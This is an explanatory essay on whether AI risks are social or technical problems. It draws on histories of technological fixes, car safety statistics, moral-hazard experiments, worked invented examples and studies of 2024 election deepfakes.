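# The argument that an AI risk is social rather than technical

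## What it means to call an AI risk social rather than technical

An AI system can do harm when it makes mistakes, when someone uses it to hurt others, or when it pursues goals that nobody intended. Some proposals for reducing the harm change the system, for example by adding a filter, training it differently or putting a hidden mark in its output. Others change the world around it through law, institutions, money or education. The "social, not technical" argument holds that a particular AI risk comes from people and institutions, so technical safeguards are the wrong remedy or a minor one. Engineers and their critics argued in similar terms about water supply, birth control and car crashes in the 1960s.

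A 2023 exchange over OpenAI's "superalignment" plan is typical. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed to build an AI system about as capable as a human researcher and use it to work on aligning far more capable ones. A reply in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, called the plan hare-brained and argued that "the impacts of technology on society can't be addressed using technology alone." It said safe AI also requires attention to exploitative labour, misappropriated data, ecological damage and the likely use of AI for surveillance. It added that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because democratic institutions should decide which risks and values count.

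The reply combines several complaints. One concerns scope, since data workers could still be underpaid even if the system were perfectly aligned. Another concerns authority, and a third concerns priority, since the writer wants existing harms dealt with first. None of these implies that OpenAI's plan would fail at the job OpenAI set for it. The only objection that does is that OpenAI would first have to align the AI that does the alignment research, and that objection is technical. The writer also grants that alignment research may be useful, so someone could accept nearly all of the reply and still fund the research. The "social, not technical" argument has at least five versions, and evidence can refute one without weakening the others.

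### Terms for judging a remedy

A *technical measure* is a change to a model, product, file format or piece of infrastructure that is meant to reduce harm, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for malware. A *social measure* is a change to law, incentives, institutions, norms or education with the same purpose. For example, making banks refund fraud victims gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. Many policies are both, because a law can require a technical measure.

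Three more terms describe how much a measure achieves, and an invented case shows how they fit together. Suppose fraudsters pull off 1,000 scams a year with a chatbot's help and would have managed 800 without it. The *marginal risk*, meaning the harm the AI system adds beyond what people could already do, is 200 scams. The developer now adds a filter that blocks 100 scams, and the fraudsters recover 40 of those by switching to another chatbot. *Displacement* is the share of blocked harm that returns by another route, here 40 percent. The net effect is

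100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60 scams prevented.

Sixty scams are 30 percent of the scams the chatbot added and 6 percent of all the scams. Someone who wants to dismiss the filter will quote the 6 percent, and the company that built it will probably quote the 100.

A *bottleneck* is the step that limits how much harm occurs, so easing the other steps changes little. If fraudsters' main difficulty is finding bank accounts to receive the money, a chatbot that writes better messages saves them some typing but adds few scams. The chatbot's marginal risk is then small even without a filter, and freezing accounts faster would reduce fraud more than any filter would.

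The cause of fraud is obviously social, since people commit fraud because they want money, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on that. The choice of remedy should depend on where an intervention would prevent the most harm for its cost, which can be far from the cause.

### Five ancestors of the argument

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). A technological fix is a technical measure used to reduce a problem without removing its social causes. Weinberg meant the term as a recommendation, but critics now use it as an insult.

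In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued for technological fixes because they require far fewer people to make decisions than social solutions do. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading many people to change. It is therefore worth asking whether a social problem can be turned into a technological one. Weinberg's best illustration is a dispute over water in dry regions. The "social engineer" wants people to use less water or stop moving to California. The technologist thinks persuasion is slow and uncertain, asks what right anyone has to forbid green lawns and swimming pools, and proposes to desalinate seawater with cheap nuclear power. Weinberg sided with the technologist but agreed that people should waste less water.

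In the same article, Weinberg concedes most of what critics have said since. He writes that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", that they replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into effect takes social action. "Technology will never replace social engineering", he writes, but it can give the social engineer more options and more time.

Weinberg's own examples have a mixed record. Huge nuclear desalting plants did not appear on the world's dry coasts within the ten to twenty years Weinberg expected, though desalination grew later, mostly using other sources of energy. Within a few years, women in India complained of side effects and poor follow-up care with the contraceptive coil, which Weinberg had called probably the most important new fix. The example that held up best, to which Weinberg gave a single sentence, was Ralph Nader's observation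 that safer cars would cut traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach careful driving.

Two years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) described a class of problems with "no technical solution". Hardin defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in human values or morality. His central example is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, worth +1, while all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, worth −1. If ten herdsmen share that harm equally, each gains +1 − 0.1 = +0.9 by adding an animal, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Better grass only postpones the failure, because the incentive to add animals remains. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

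This argument is stronger than the slogan people have made of it, because it names a mechanism by which the technical gain disappears. Anyone who says that an AI risk has no technical solution in Hardin's sense needs to identify a similar mechanism. Hardin's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out solutions that change technique *alone*. Technology can still help a social rule work, as a fence does by making a limit on grazing much easier to enforce.

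The argument's most quoted phrase, "wicked problem", comes from "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973) by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley. They contrasted wicked planning problems with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and the planner can never declare it solved. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and every attempt has consequences that the planner cannot undo. People can also explain a wicked problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy they look for. Of the ten properties Rittel and Webber listed, this one bears directly on the dispute about AI. Their example was street crime, which can be explained by too few police, too many guns, bad laws or poor opportunities, each of which suggests a different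 remedy. But parts of a wicked problem can be tame, and people can fit better locks without agreeing on what causes crime.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, popularised "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). The word is a critics' name for treating a social problem as if a piece of technology could settle it. Morozov discusses a kitchen bin with a camera in the lid, which photographs what a household throws away and posts the pictures to Facebook so that shame and competition will improve recycling. The device might well work. Morozov's objection is that its designers skipped an argument about what citizens owe one another and why, and put a game in its place. That is a complaint about how someone framed the problem, and measurements of recycling rates cannot answer it. (Andrew Selbst and colleagues brought a related warning into machine learning in 2019, with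 a list of "traps" for people who design fair algorithms.)

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson took up a more practical question in *Nature* in 2008: how can a policymaker tell in advance which problems a technological fix will help with? They compared vaccination, where research has brought steady progress, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no dominant method. Their three rules, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces, are these:

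1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution.
2. People must be able to assess the effects of the fix by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research and development is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

A vaccine passes all three rules. Almost everything needed to prevent the disease is in the vial, so it works even when the people delivering it are badly organised. Sarewitz and Nelson pointed out that American vaccination succeeds despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system" (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). A reading method fails the first rule because its results depend on the teacher, the child and the school. Improvement is much harder when knowledge has to be put into practice through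 training, incentives and organisations.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technological advance. They give the example of Alessandro Volta, who invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind it and no standard core to improve. They recommend using the rules to weed out unpromising routes. For judging AI safeguards, the first rule is probably the most useful of the three, because it directs attention to what the technology leaves for people to do.

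### Car safety, where both sides were right

For the first half of the twentieth century, American safety campaigns mostly blamed drivers for crashes and relied on education and enforcement to prevent them. Manufacturers had good reason to favor this view, since it didn't require them to change their cars. Nader, a lawyer, and William Haddon, a physician, did much to change it. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader attacked the design of the Chevrolet Corvair and the industry's neglect of crash protection. Haddon treated crash injury as an epidemiologist would. Injury happens when energy reaches the body faster than the body can absorb it, and changes to the person, the vehicle or the surroundings can prevent or limit it before, during or after the crash. For example, a driver's mistake may cause a crash in which a rigid steering column kills the driver. Congress passed vehicle safety legislation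 in 1966, and Haddon became the first head of the new federal safety agency.

The best accounting of what followed is *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It multiplies the measured effects of each technology. Among 1,000 drivers who died in frontal collisions with other vehicles in cars of 1960 design, energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if the drivers wore them, would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and air bags would have cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Kahane applied this reasoning in reverse to each year's actual deaths and estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012.

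| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 (Kahane) | What it asks of the people in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | Buckle up on every trip |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 | Nothing |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | Very little |
| Improved door locks | 42,135 | Nothing |
| Child safety seats | 9,891 | Buy one and fit it correctly |

NHTSA has since raised the total. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the agency credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019.

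The timing of the gains makes them weaker evidence for Nader and Weinberg than the totals suggest. Federal rules put belts in new cars from 1968. By 1978 all the vehicle technologies together were saving about 4,000 people a year, and that figure hardly changed over the next six years. From 1984 to 1988 it rose from 4,835 to about 11,300. The cars had not changed much, but states had started to pass laws requiring people to wear their belts. In Sarewitz and Nelson's terms, a steering column embodies nearly all of the cause and effect, while a belt leaves one essential step to the driver, and too few drivers were taking that step. Kahane's totals credit the lives to the vehicle because a belt law saves nobody without belts, but one could as fairly credit the law.

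Drink-driving is the strongest case for the social side. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* reports that traffic deaths involving alcohol fell from 25,165 in 1982 to 17,274 in 1995, while other traffic deaths rose from 18,780 to 24,524. If the alcohol-related deaths had risen in proportion, there would have been about 32,900 of them in 1995. That is roughly 15,600 more than the actual number, close to the 16,265 lives that Kahane credits all vehicle technologies with saving that year. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some lives twice. For the whole period from 1982 to 2001, the same kind of comparison gives around 150,000 lives saved by less drinking and driving, and around 130,000 by more use of seat belts.

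It is harder to say how much of this was due to law and enforcement. The National Safety Council, in *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, credits visible policing and minimum drinking ages, among other programmes. Consistent with this, alcohol-related deaths among people aged 15 to 20 fell by 59 percent from 1982 to 1995, the steepest drop of any age group. A fall in the number of young drivers explains some of that, but not why alcohol's share of deaths within this group fell from 63 to 36 percent. But Freeman (2005), in *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities*, found no evidence that lowering the legal blood-alcohol limit to 0.08 reduced fatality rates. Drink-driving law covers several measures, and some may have done very little.

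Over the longer run, vehicle improvements and other changes contributed almost equally to road safety. Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane estimates that better vehicles, with belt use included, cut the risk to 44 percent of its old level and that everything else (roads, medicine, sobriety, an ageing population) cut it to 43 percent. Multiplied together, these give the 19 percent of the 1960 risk that remained in 2012. The near-equality is partly a coincidence of how the effects are grouped, but the estimates rule out the claim that either kind of measure was unimportant.

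Two objections from this history reappear in AI debates. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars would take more risks, shifting deaths to pedestrians. Kahane's method cannot test this displacement argument because it assumes that driving doesn't change. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the argument on seat belt laws in 2003 and found little sign of displacement. The other objection is that a technical fix relieves the pressure for reform. Kahane accepts that without safer vehicles, the public might have demanded much stricter licensing and lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of the deaths, but doubts that these measures would have worked as efficiently.

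### Why the argument keeps returning in AI

Harm from an AI system usually involves several parties. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a user asks for something, a platform spreads the result and a victim believes it. Any of these steps could plausibly be called the cause, so Rittel and Webber's point about explanations applies. Professions also have different remedies available. An engineer can ship a filter next month but can't pass a law, and the reverse is true of a lawyer or a sociologist. People tend to see most clearly the part of a problem that their own tools can address, and the diagnosis that prevails affects who gets grants, jobs and seats on advisory panels.

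The diagnosis also affects who gets blamed. The reply to OpenAI objects that talk of alignment presents AI companies as protecting the public from rogue machines, when those companies build the systems that may do the harm. So the critic suspects that the technical diagnosis suits the industry. In the car case, the social diagnosis suited the industry, because a crash blamed on a careless driver was not treated as an engineering failure. An AI company that blames a "bad actor" for misusing its model resembles the carmakers of the 1950s. It is useful to know whose interests a diagnosis serves, but this is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is correct.

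*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues against a stereotype that many people hold, which divides the dispute between two communities. In this stereotype, an "Ethics" camp works on bias, inequality and the treatment of workers and thinks the problems are social, while an "Alignment" camp worries about human extinction and thinks the problems are technical. The communities do have different roots. One grew out of research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, and the other out of control theory and the rationalist and effective altruist movements. But they overlap, each is divided internally, and both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability at AI companies. The quarrel that prompted the essay also fits the stereotype badly. It was over an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned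 with extreme risks. Although the letter came from the supposedly technical camp, it asked for a social measure, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

According to the essay, the main difference is in how likely people think AI systems are to escape human control. Two people who disagree about that will disagree about almost every safeguard, and they can argue for a long time about whether a risk is "social" or "technical" before either notices the underlying disagreement.

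## Identify which claim is being made and test it

Suppose the chatbot developer in the fraud example proposes its filter, and someone answers that fraud is a social problem. The person could be making any of five claims, and only one of them would make the filter useless if it were true.

| Claim | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is social | "People commit fraud because they want money." | Fraud rises and falls with penalties or poverty while the technology stays the same | The harm occurs without any change in motives or institutions, as when a software fault sends payments to the wrong account |
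| No technical measure can work | "Whatever the filter blocks, fraudsters will get somewhere else." | A mechanism that cancels the gain, or field trials in which nearly all the blocked harm comes back | One field trial in which total harm falls and stays down |
| Social measures do more good for the effort | "The same money would stop more fraud if banks spent it on freezing accounts faster." | Estimates of harm avoided per pound for both measures, over the same years | Estimates that favour the filter, or signs that nobody can get the reform adopted |
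| Someone other than the developer is responsible | "Banks move the money, so banks should stop the fraud." | Another party has more control, better information or a clear legal duty | The developer can foresee the harm and prevent it more cheaply than anyone else |
| The goal is a value choice | "Engineers shouldn't decide how many honest messages to block for each scam they stop." | People who agree on all the facts still want different settings | People with opposed values accept the same correction |

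The claim about causes is usually true, but it does the least to settle whether a technical measure is worthwhile. The claim that no technical measure can work would rule out the filter, but people often infer it from a weaker claim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, because human objectives are hard to specify, technical guarantees have limits, and AI systems act in a society that keeps changing. It concludes that technical alignment should "complement, rather than substitute for" political and institutional measures. Although the title may suggest giving up on technical alignment, the argument rules out only a complete technical solution, and technical work can still be useful.

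The word "inappropriate" is similarly ambiguous. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to make the output of language models more diverse, acknowledges critics who find technical interventions inappropriate for "what is fundamentally a social justice problem". This could mean either that the interventions will fail or that they are the wrong kind of response even if they succeed. A trial can test only the first claim. The paper accepts that its own method risks solutionism and defends it as "one lever among many", but this defence works only against the claim that the interventions will fail.

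American voters seem to think that several parties can be responsible for AI at once, although claims about responsibility tend to assume that only one is. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2026) reports, 54 percent wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, 51 percent said the same of the federal government and 39 percent of state governments. These figures add up to 144 percent, so many respondents must have picked more than one. A poll can't establish who is responsible. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, because the person to blame for a harm, such as a burglar, is often not the person best placed to prevent it, such as a householder who can buy a lock.

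Surveys are more informative about value choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between possible ways of regulating AI. Respondents favoured rules that put safety ahead of innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly four times the gap on whether governments or companies should do the regulating. The preference for safety held in every country, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference between government and company regulation. So people disagree about who should regulate AI, and engineering can't resolve that disagreement. The results aren't evidence about whether a given safeguard works, and someone who shows that a goal is contested still has to show that the safeguard depends on the contested part of that goal.

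### A cause does not pick its remedy

Car theft has a social cause, but its most successful remedy may be a technical one, the electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the right key. The European Union made the device compulsory in all new cars. *The engine immobiliser* uses that rule to estimate that the device reduced theft by about 40 percent, after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without it. The device cost €50 a car, and 34 cars had to be fitted to prevent one theft, so each prevented theft cost about €1,700.

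The immobiliser didn't change anyone's reasons for stealing. It worked without any effort from drivers, so it does well on Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule. But it took a law to put the device in every new car, and that also affected how easily thieves could find unprotected cars. Russell Webster, who writes about research on drugs and crime, summarises a study by Nick Morgan and colleagues that compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. At first the devices had little effect, because thieves switched to older, unprotected cars. Once most cars had them, theft dropped sharply. An early trial could therefore have wrongly suggested that immobilisers merely move crime around. Displacement depends on how many alternatives remain, so a rule that covers everyone can reduce it.

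The converse case is a harm with a technical cause and a social remedy. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) looks at language models in emergencies, where mistakes can do serious harm. The mistakes come from the models, which are erratic and hard to predict, but the paper recommends training and employing more professional human interpreters rather than building a better model, particularly where nobody can guarantee that the technology is safe. This is sensible if an interpreter who speaks the caller's language is available at any hour. If not, the choice is between an unreliable model and no interpreter, and knowing that the errors have a technical cause doesn't show which is better.

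### Partial measures and false comfort

The relevant comparison is with what would happen without a measure, but people reject good measures for being incomplete. In Kahane's figures for frontal collisions, air bags did not prevent about three quarters of the remaining deaths, and few people now think that is a reason to remove them.

The objection that a fix is incomplete is stronger when a single failure would do most of the damage. If one leaked copy of a dangerous file is enough, stopping 90 percent of attempts to copy it may only delay the harm. Rare failures can also add up to a substantial risk when a system is very widely used, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out. Someone who makes this objection should be able to explain why the remaining failures would cause nearly as much harm as there would be without the fix.

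The opposite error is to adopt a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" in AI. It includes model-focused audits and documentation among them, because organisations carry these out without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. The demand for evidence seems right, but an unvalidated audit can still reduce harm if somebody has to fix the problems it finds.

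The same paper argues that specific technical solutions cannot make AI safe, since safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives. Car safety supports only part of this claim. The energy-absorbing steering column was a technical improvement that saved lives without any change in how people drove.

False comfort does harm by leading people to drop other precautions. *LLMs in the Real World* notes that sellers of AI products often suggest, directly or indirectly, that customers can do without the human element. A hospital that buys a translation tool and lets its interpreters go may end up with more errors than before, even if the tool performs exactly as it did in testing. Accuracy tests of the tool would miss this, so someone also has to check what happened to the other precautions after the hospital adopted it.

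### Counting what a measure and a reform each avoid

A simple formula puts most of these disputes in one place:

harm avoided = harm × share passing through the route × coverage × effectiveness × (1 − displacement)

The *route* is the channel that the measure acts on, such as chatbots. *Coverage* is the share of that route that has the measure in place, and *effectiveness* is the share of covered incidents that it blocks. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and half of them involve a chatbot. The filter covers 80 percent of chatbot use and blocks 60 percent of the incidents it covers, and 30 percent of the blocked incidents return by another route. Then the filter avoids

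1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 168 incidents a year.

Now suppose a banking reform would halve the harm, but only from year six, because it takes five years to pass and put into effect.

| Invented case | Avoided in years 1–5 | Avoided in years 6–10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 840 | 840 | 1,680 |
| Reform alone | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Both | 840 | 2,920 | 3,760 |

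When both are in place from year six, the filter leaves 832 incidents a year and the reform halves those to 416, so together they avoid 584 a year. The combined total is less than the sum of the separate totals because the reform leaves fewer incidents for the filter to catch.

The reform ranks first, so the claim that the social measure does more good is correct here. Skipping the filter would still allow 1,260 more incidents, most of them in the years before the reform takes effect. The ranking also depends on timing, because if the reform takes effect in year eight instead of year six, it prevents 1,500 incidents and ranks below the filter.

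The formula also makes some of the claims more precise. The claim that no technical measure can work means that displacement is close to 1 or that one of the other shares is close to zero. With displacement at 0.9, for example, the filter avoids only 24 incidents a year. False comfort raises the harm that remains. If people grow careless and the other 832 incidents increase by about a fifth, the filter's whole benefit disappears. The formula leaves out the honest messages that the filter blocks. How much weight to give them is a value choice, and so is what counts as an incident.

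### Does a fix weaken support for reform?

So far the calculation assumes that the filter does not affect the reform's prospects. Critics of technological fixes often argue that it does, and this is probably their best argument. Climate policy researchers call the worry "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where insured people may take more risks. The public may lose interest in cutting emissions if it hears that a technology could limit global warming.

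Some of the clearest evidence that this can happen comes from nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. In American experiments published in 2019, participants decided whether to introduce a carbon tax. When the tax was the only option, 70 percent chose it. When they could also sign households up to renewable electricity by default, support for the tax fell to 55 percent, even though they were free to choose both. In a version that stressed the tax's cost, adding the electricity nudge reduced support from 45 to 26 percent. Adding a retirement savings nudge instead left support at 44 percent, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among people with expertise. Among graduates of a public policy school, support for the tax was 76 percent when it came first and 59 percent when the nudge did.

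Other experiments found no such effect. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) asked Iranians and Australian students to rate ten climate policies. Some saw mostly personal lifestyle changes and others saw mostly government action, but the mix made no difference to how strongly they supported government policies. A second experiment, with about 625 Australians from the general public, gave each participant either policies of only one kind or a science quiz, and again found no effect. However, these participants rated lists and never had to decide on a tax with a cheaper option beside it, which is the situation that changed the Americans' responses and the one that legislators usually face.

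Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a closer analogy than a nudge or a change of diet because it is a technical measure. Most recent studies have not found that learning about it weakens support for other climate action. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* reports an experiment in which 2,284 Americans could donate to climate charities and click through to petitions, and information about geoengineering had no significant effect on either. A 2024 survey experiment with 2,509 Americans also found no loss of support for cutting emissions. Participants who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology would solve the problem without such cuts, perhaps because spraying chemicals into the upper atmosphere sounds like a desperate measure.

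Differences in presentation explain some of the disagreement. In 2019, Raimi and colleagues found that describing geoengineering so optimistically that little else seemed necessary lowered support for emissions cuts, but a more moderate description did not. SRM360, a group that follows research on reflecting sunlight, interprets the wider evidence the same way in *Navigating Plan C*. In the carbon tax experiments, telling people how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60 to 72 percent and hardly changed support for the nudge.

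Voluntary action by companies is the closest parallel to an AI developer's own safeguards, and the evidence there is less favourable to the fix. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict environmental rules among voters, environmental activists and government officials. Companies might, for example, head off a ban on plastic food packaging by promising to use recycled plastic (Malhotra, 2019). In simulations, supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry adopted a weak programme, and 4 percent if it adopted a demanding one. The number of companies that joined mattered more than what they had agreed to do.

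Some loss of support is reasonable. In the invented case, the reform prevents 2,500 incidents by itself but only 2,080 more once the filter is in place, so a well-informed voter should want it slightly less. The packaging result is troubling because a weak promise reduced support for regulation nearly as much as a strong one.

Measures might also compete for public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers rate catastrophe as more of a possibility, without consistently lowering their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. One of the three experiments suggested that readers saw immediate harms as having less impact, but the next did not repeat the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually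 Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post that discusses the paper, argues for a general presumption that such claims of distraction are false. That looks like a fair default for public concern. It is less safe for a safety team's working hours or a parliament's timetable, which the experiments did not measure, because time spent there on one thing is lost to another.

### When the two compete

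If a budget can pay for only one of the filter and the reform, the reform is the better choice in the invented case, because it avoids 2,500 incidents and the filter avoids 1,680. But if the reform costs ten times as much, the filter avoids almost seven times as many incidents per pound, and a funder who can't afford the reform should buy the filter. Often the two don't share a budget, because a developer's engineers can't pass a banking law in the time they would have spent on a filter.

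The claim that the filter competes politically with the reform is harder to dismiss. If the filter reduces pressure for the reform and so delays it, each year of delay allows 416 incidents that the two together would have prevented. The filter's contribution was 1,260 prevented incidents, so a three-year delay would cancel nearly all of it.

The filter might also reduce the chance that the reform happens. We can roughly estimate how much this matters by using Malhotra's percentages as the chance of reform in the invented case. These percentages come from simulations about environmental rules, so they are not forecasts for any AI law. The weak filter here blocks 10 percent of the incidents it covers instead of 60 percent.

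| What the industry adopts | Avoided per year by the filter | Chance of reform | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68% | 1,700 |
| Strong filter | 168 | 4% | 1,763 |
| Weak filter | 28 | 16% | 669 |

The strong filter prevents roughly enough fraud to make up for nearly ending the reform's chances. The weak filter prevents some fraud, but far too little to make up for the damage it does to those chances, so on these assumptions a critic is right to oppose it. The crowding-out argument is therefore strongest against measures that look comprehensive and achieve little, and anyone who uses it needs an estimate of how well the measure works.

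The argument also holds only if the reform would otherwise have had a good chance of succeeding. With an even chance, the reform would avoid 1,250 incidents in expectation, fewer than the strong filter avoids by itself. The critic would then be giving up a working safeguard for a reform that probably wouldn't have been worth as much. Either way, publishing a measure's limits alongside it is a sensible precaution that takes little effort, since that information helped the carbon tax.

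### The questions to ask, in order

The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** Ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind about this safeguard. If the answer concerns only the cause of the harm, the safeguard is still open for discussion.
2. **Do the parties agree on what counts as harm?** If they don't, someone has to settle that before anyone can measure success, although some errors are errors on every side's view. Algorithmic bias raises this question most sharply.
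3. **What limits the harm now?** Much of the dispute over political misinformation depends on where the bottleneck is.
4. **How much harm would the measure avoid, after displacement?** Ask for a number, or at least a range, and for the conditions of the test that produced it. Watermarks in AI text are the case to try this on.
5. **Who has to act for the measure to work, and do they?** Provenance records need software, platforms and readers to do their part.
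6. **Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost?** This may be someone who bears none of the blame, as often happens with the misuse of AI models.
7. **Do the technical and social measures compete, or does each need the other?** If they compete, name the budget, the staff or the votes. If each needs the other, as may be true of alignment, ranking them is a mistake.
8. **If the measure works and nobody has adopted it, what is holding it up?** The "social, not technical" argument is one suspect, and so are cost, commercial risk and plain technical weakness. The history of text watermarks from 2022 to 2026 has some of each.

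## Find what limits the harm: political misinformation

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI to flood voters with convincing lies. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, many of which required disclaimers on synthetic media published close to a vote. Some researchers replied that political misinformation, meaning outright false claims about politics, is a social problem. They had better evidence than most people who make the "social, not technical" argument, because they identified what limits the harm and then counted cases.

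### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

The count comes from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video fabricated with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan took every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content in that year's elections around the world and classified each by whether somebody intended to deceive. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's mistake or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech.

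By this standard, 39 of the 78 cases were not deceptive. The most common kind was ordinary campaigning, with 19 cases. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his side of conversations with voters, and a clone of his voice read it aloud. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, so the worldwide collection included only 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

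Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. One video in the database showed a hired actor and used no AI. In the best-known case, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call played a fixed recording, which an impersonator could have made, and regulators fined the perpetrator $6 million under rules that apply whether or not a caller uses AI.

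Most fakes in 2024 were "cheap fakes", made without AI by using ordinary editing, actors or footage from another event. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in its collection of misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

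These findings give rough values for two terms in the formula for harm avoided. At a ratio of seven to one, AI fakes make up one eighth of the two kinds combined, so a perfect ban on them would remove 12.5 percent of the items. If campaigns paid editors to replace four fifths of the banned fakes, the total would fall by only 2.5 percent. The four-fifths figure is invented, but it is plausible because editors are so cheap. Both percentages give every item equal weight, though a fake matters more when more people see it.

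### Why more supply need not mean more harm

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had set out the reasoning behind this a year earlier, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). It goes like this:

1. False stories are already free, plentiful and easy to find, and most of them go unnoticed.
2. The average internet user still consumes very little misinformation. A small and very active group consumes most of it.
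3. People in that group don't have better access to false stories. They are more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for stories that fit what they already believe. A crude fake can satisfy them as well as a polished one.
4. Attention is finite, so new false stories mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.
5. Cheaper production therefore adds little harm unless it also creates demand or makes people cheaper to reach.

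The cost of producing misinformation can matter little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a propagandist can fake a video for $300 by hand or $3 with AI, and must spend $30,000 either way to show it to a million people. AI cuts the total cost by about 1 percent, from $30,300 to $30,003.

The effect of better fakes is limited in a similar way. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance, because people see so much more reliable news. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would help much, since political advertising has small effects, tailored or not. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted large effects had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

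This is a good argument because evidence could show that it is wrong. If people started consuming much more misinformation as AI tools spread, while trust and partisanship stayed the same, we would have reason to doubt step 4.

### Weak points in the count

A database of known cases omits whatever nobody noticed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes the evidence on 2024 as "glimpses", although it reports no widespread use of AI to deceive voters. Reporters cover a phone call from a fake president, but probably not several hundred invented people arguing in comment sections. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many entries may be missing, and mention another list with 133 entries.

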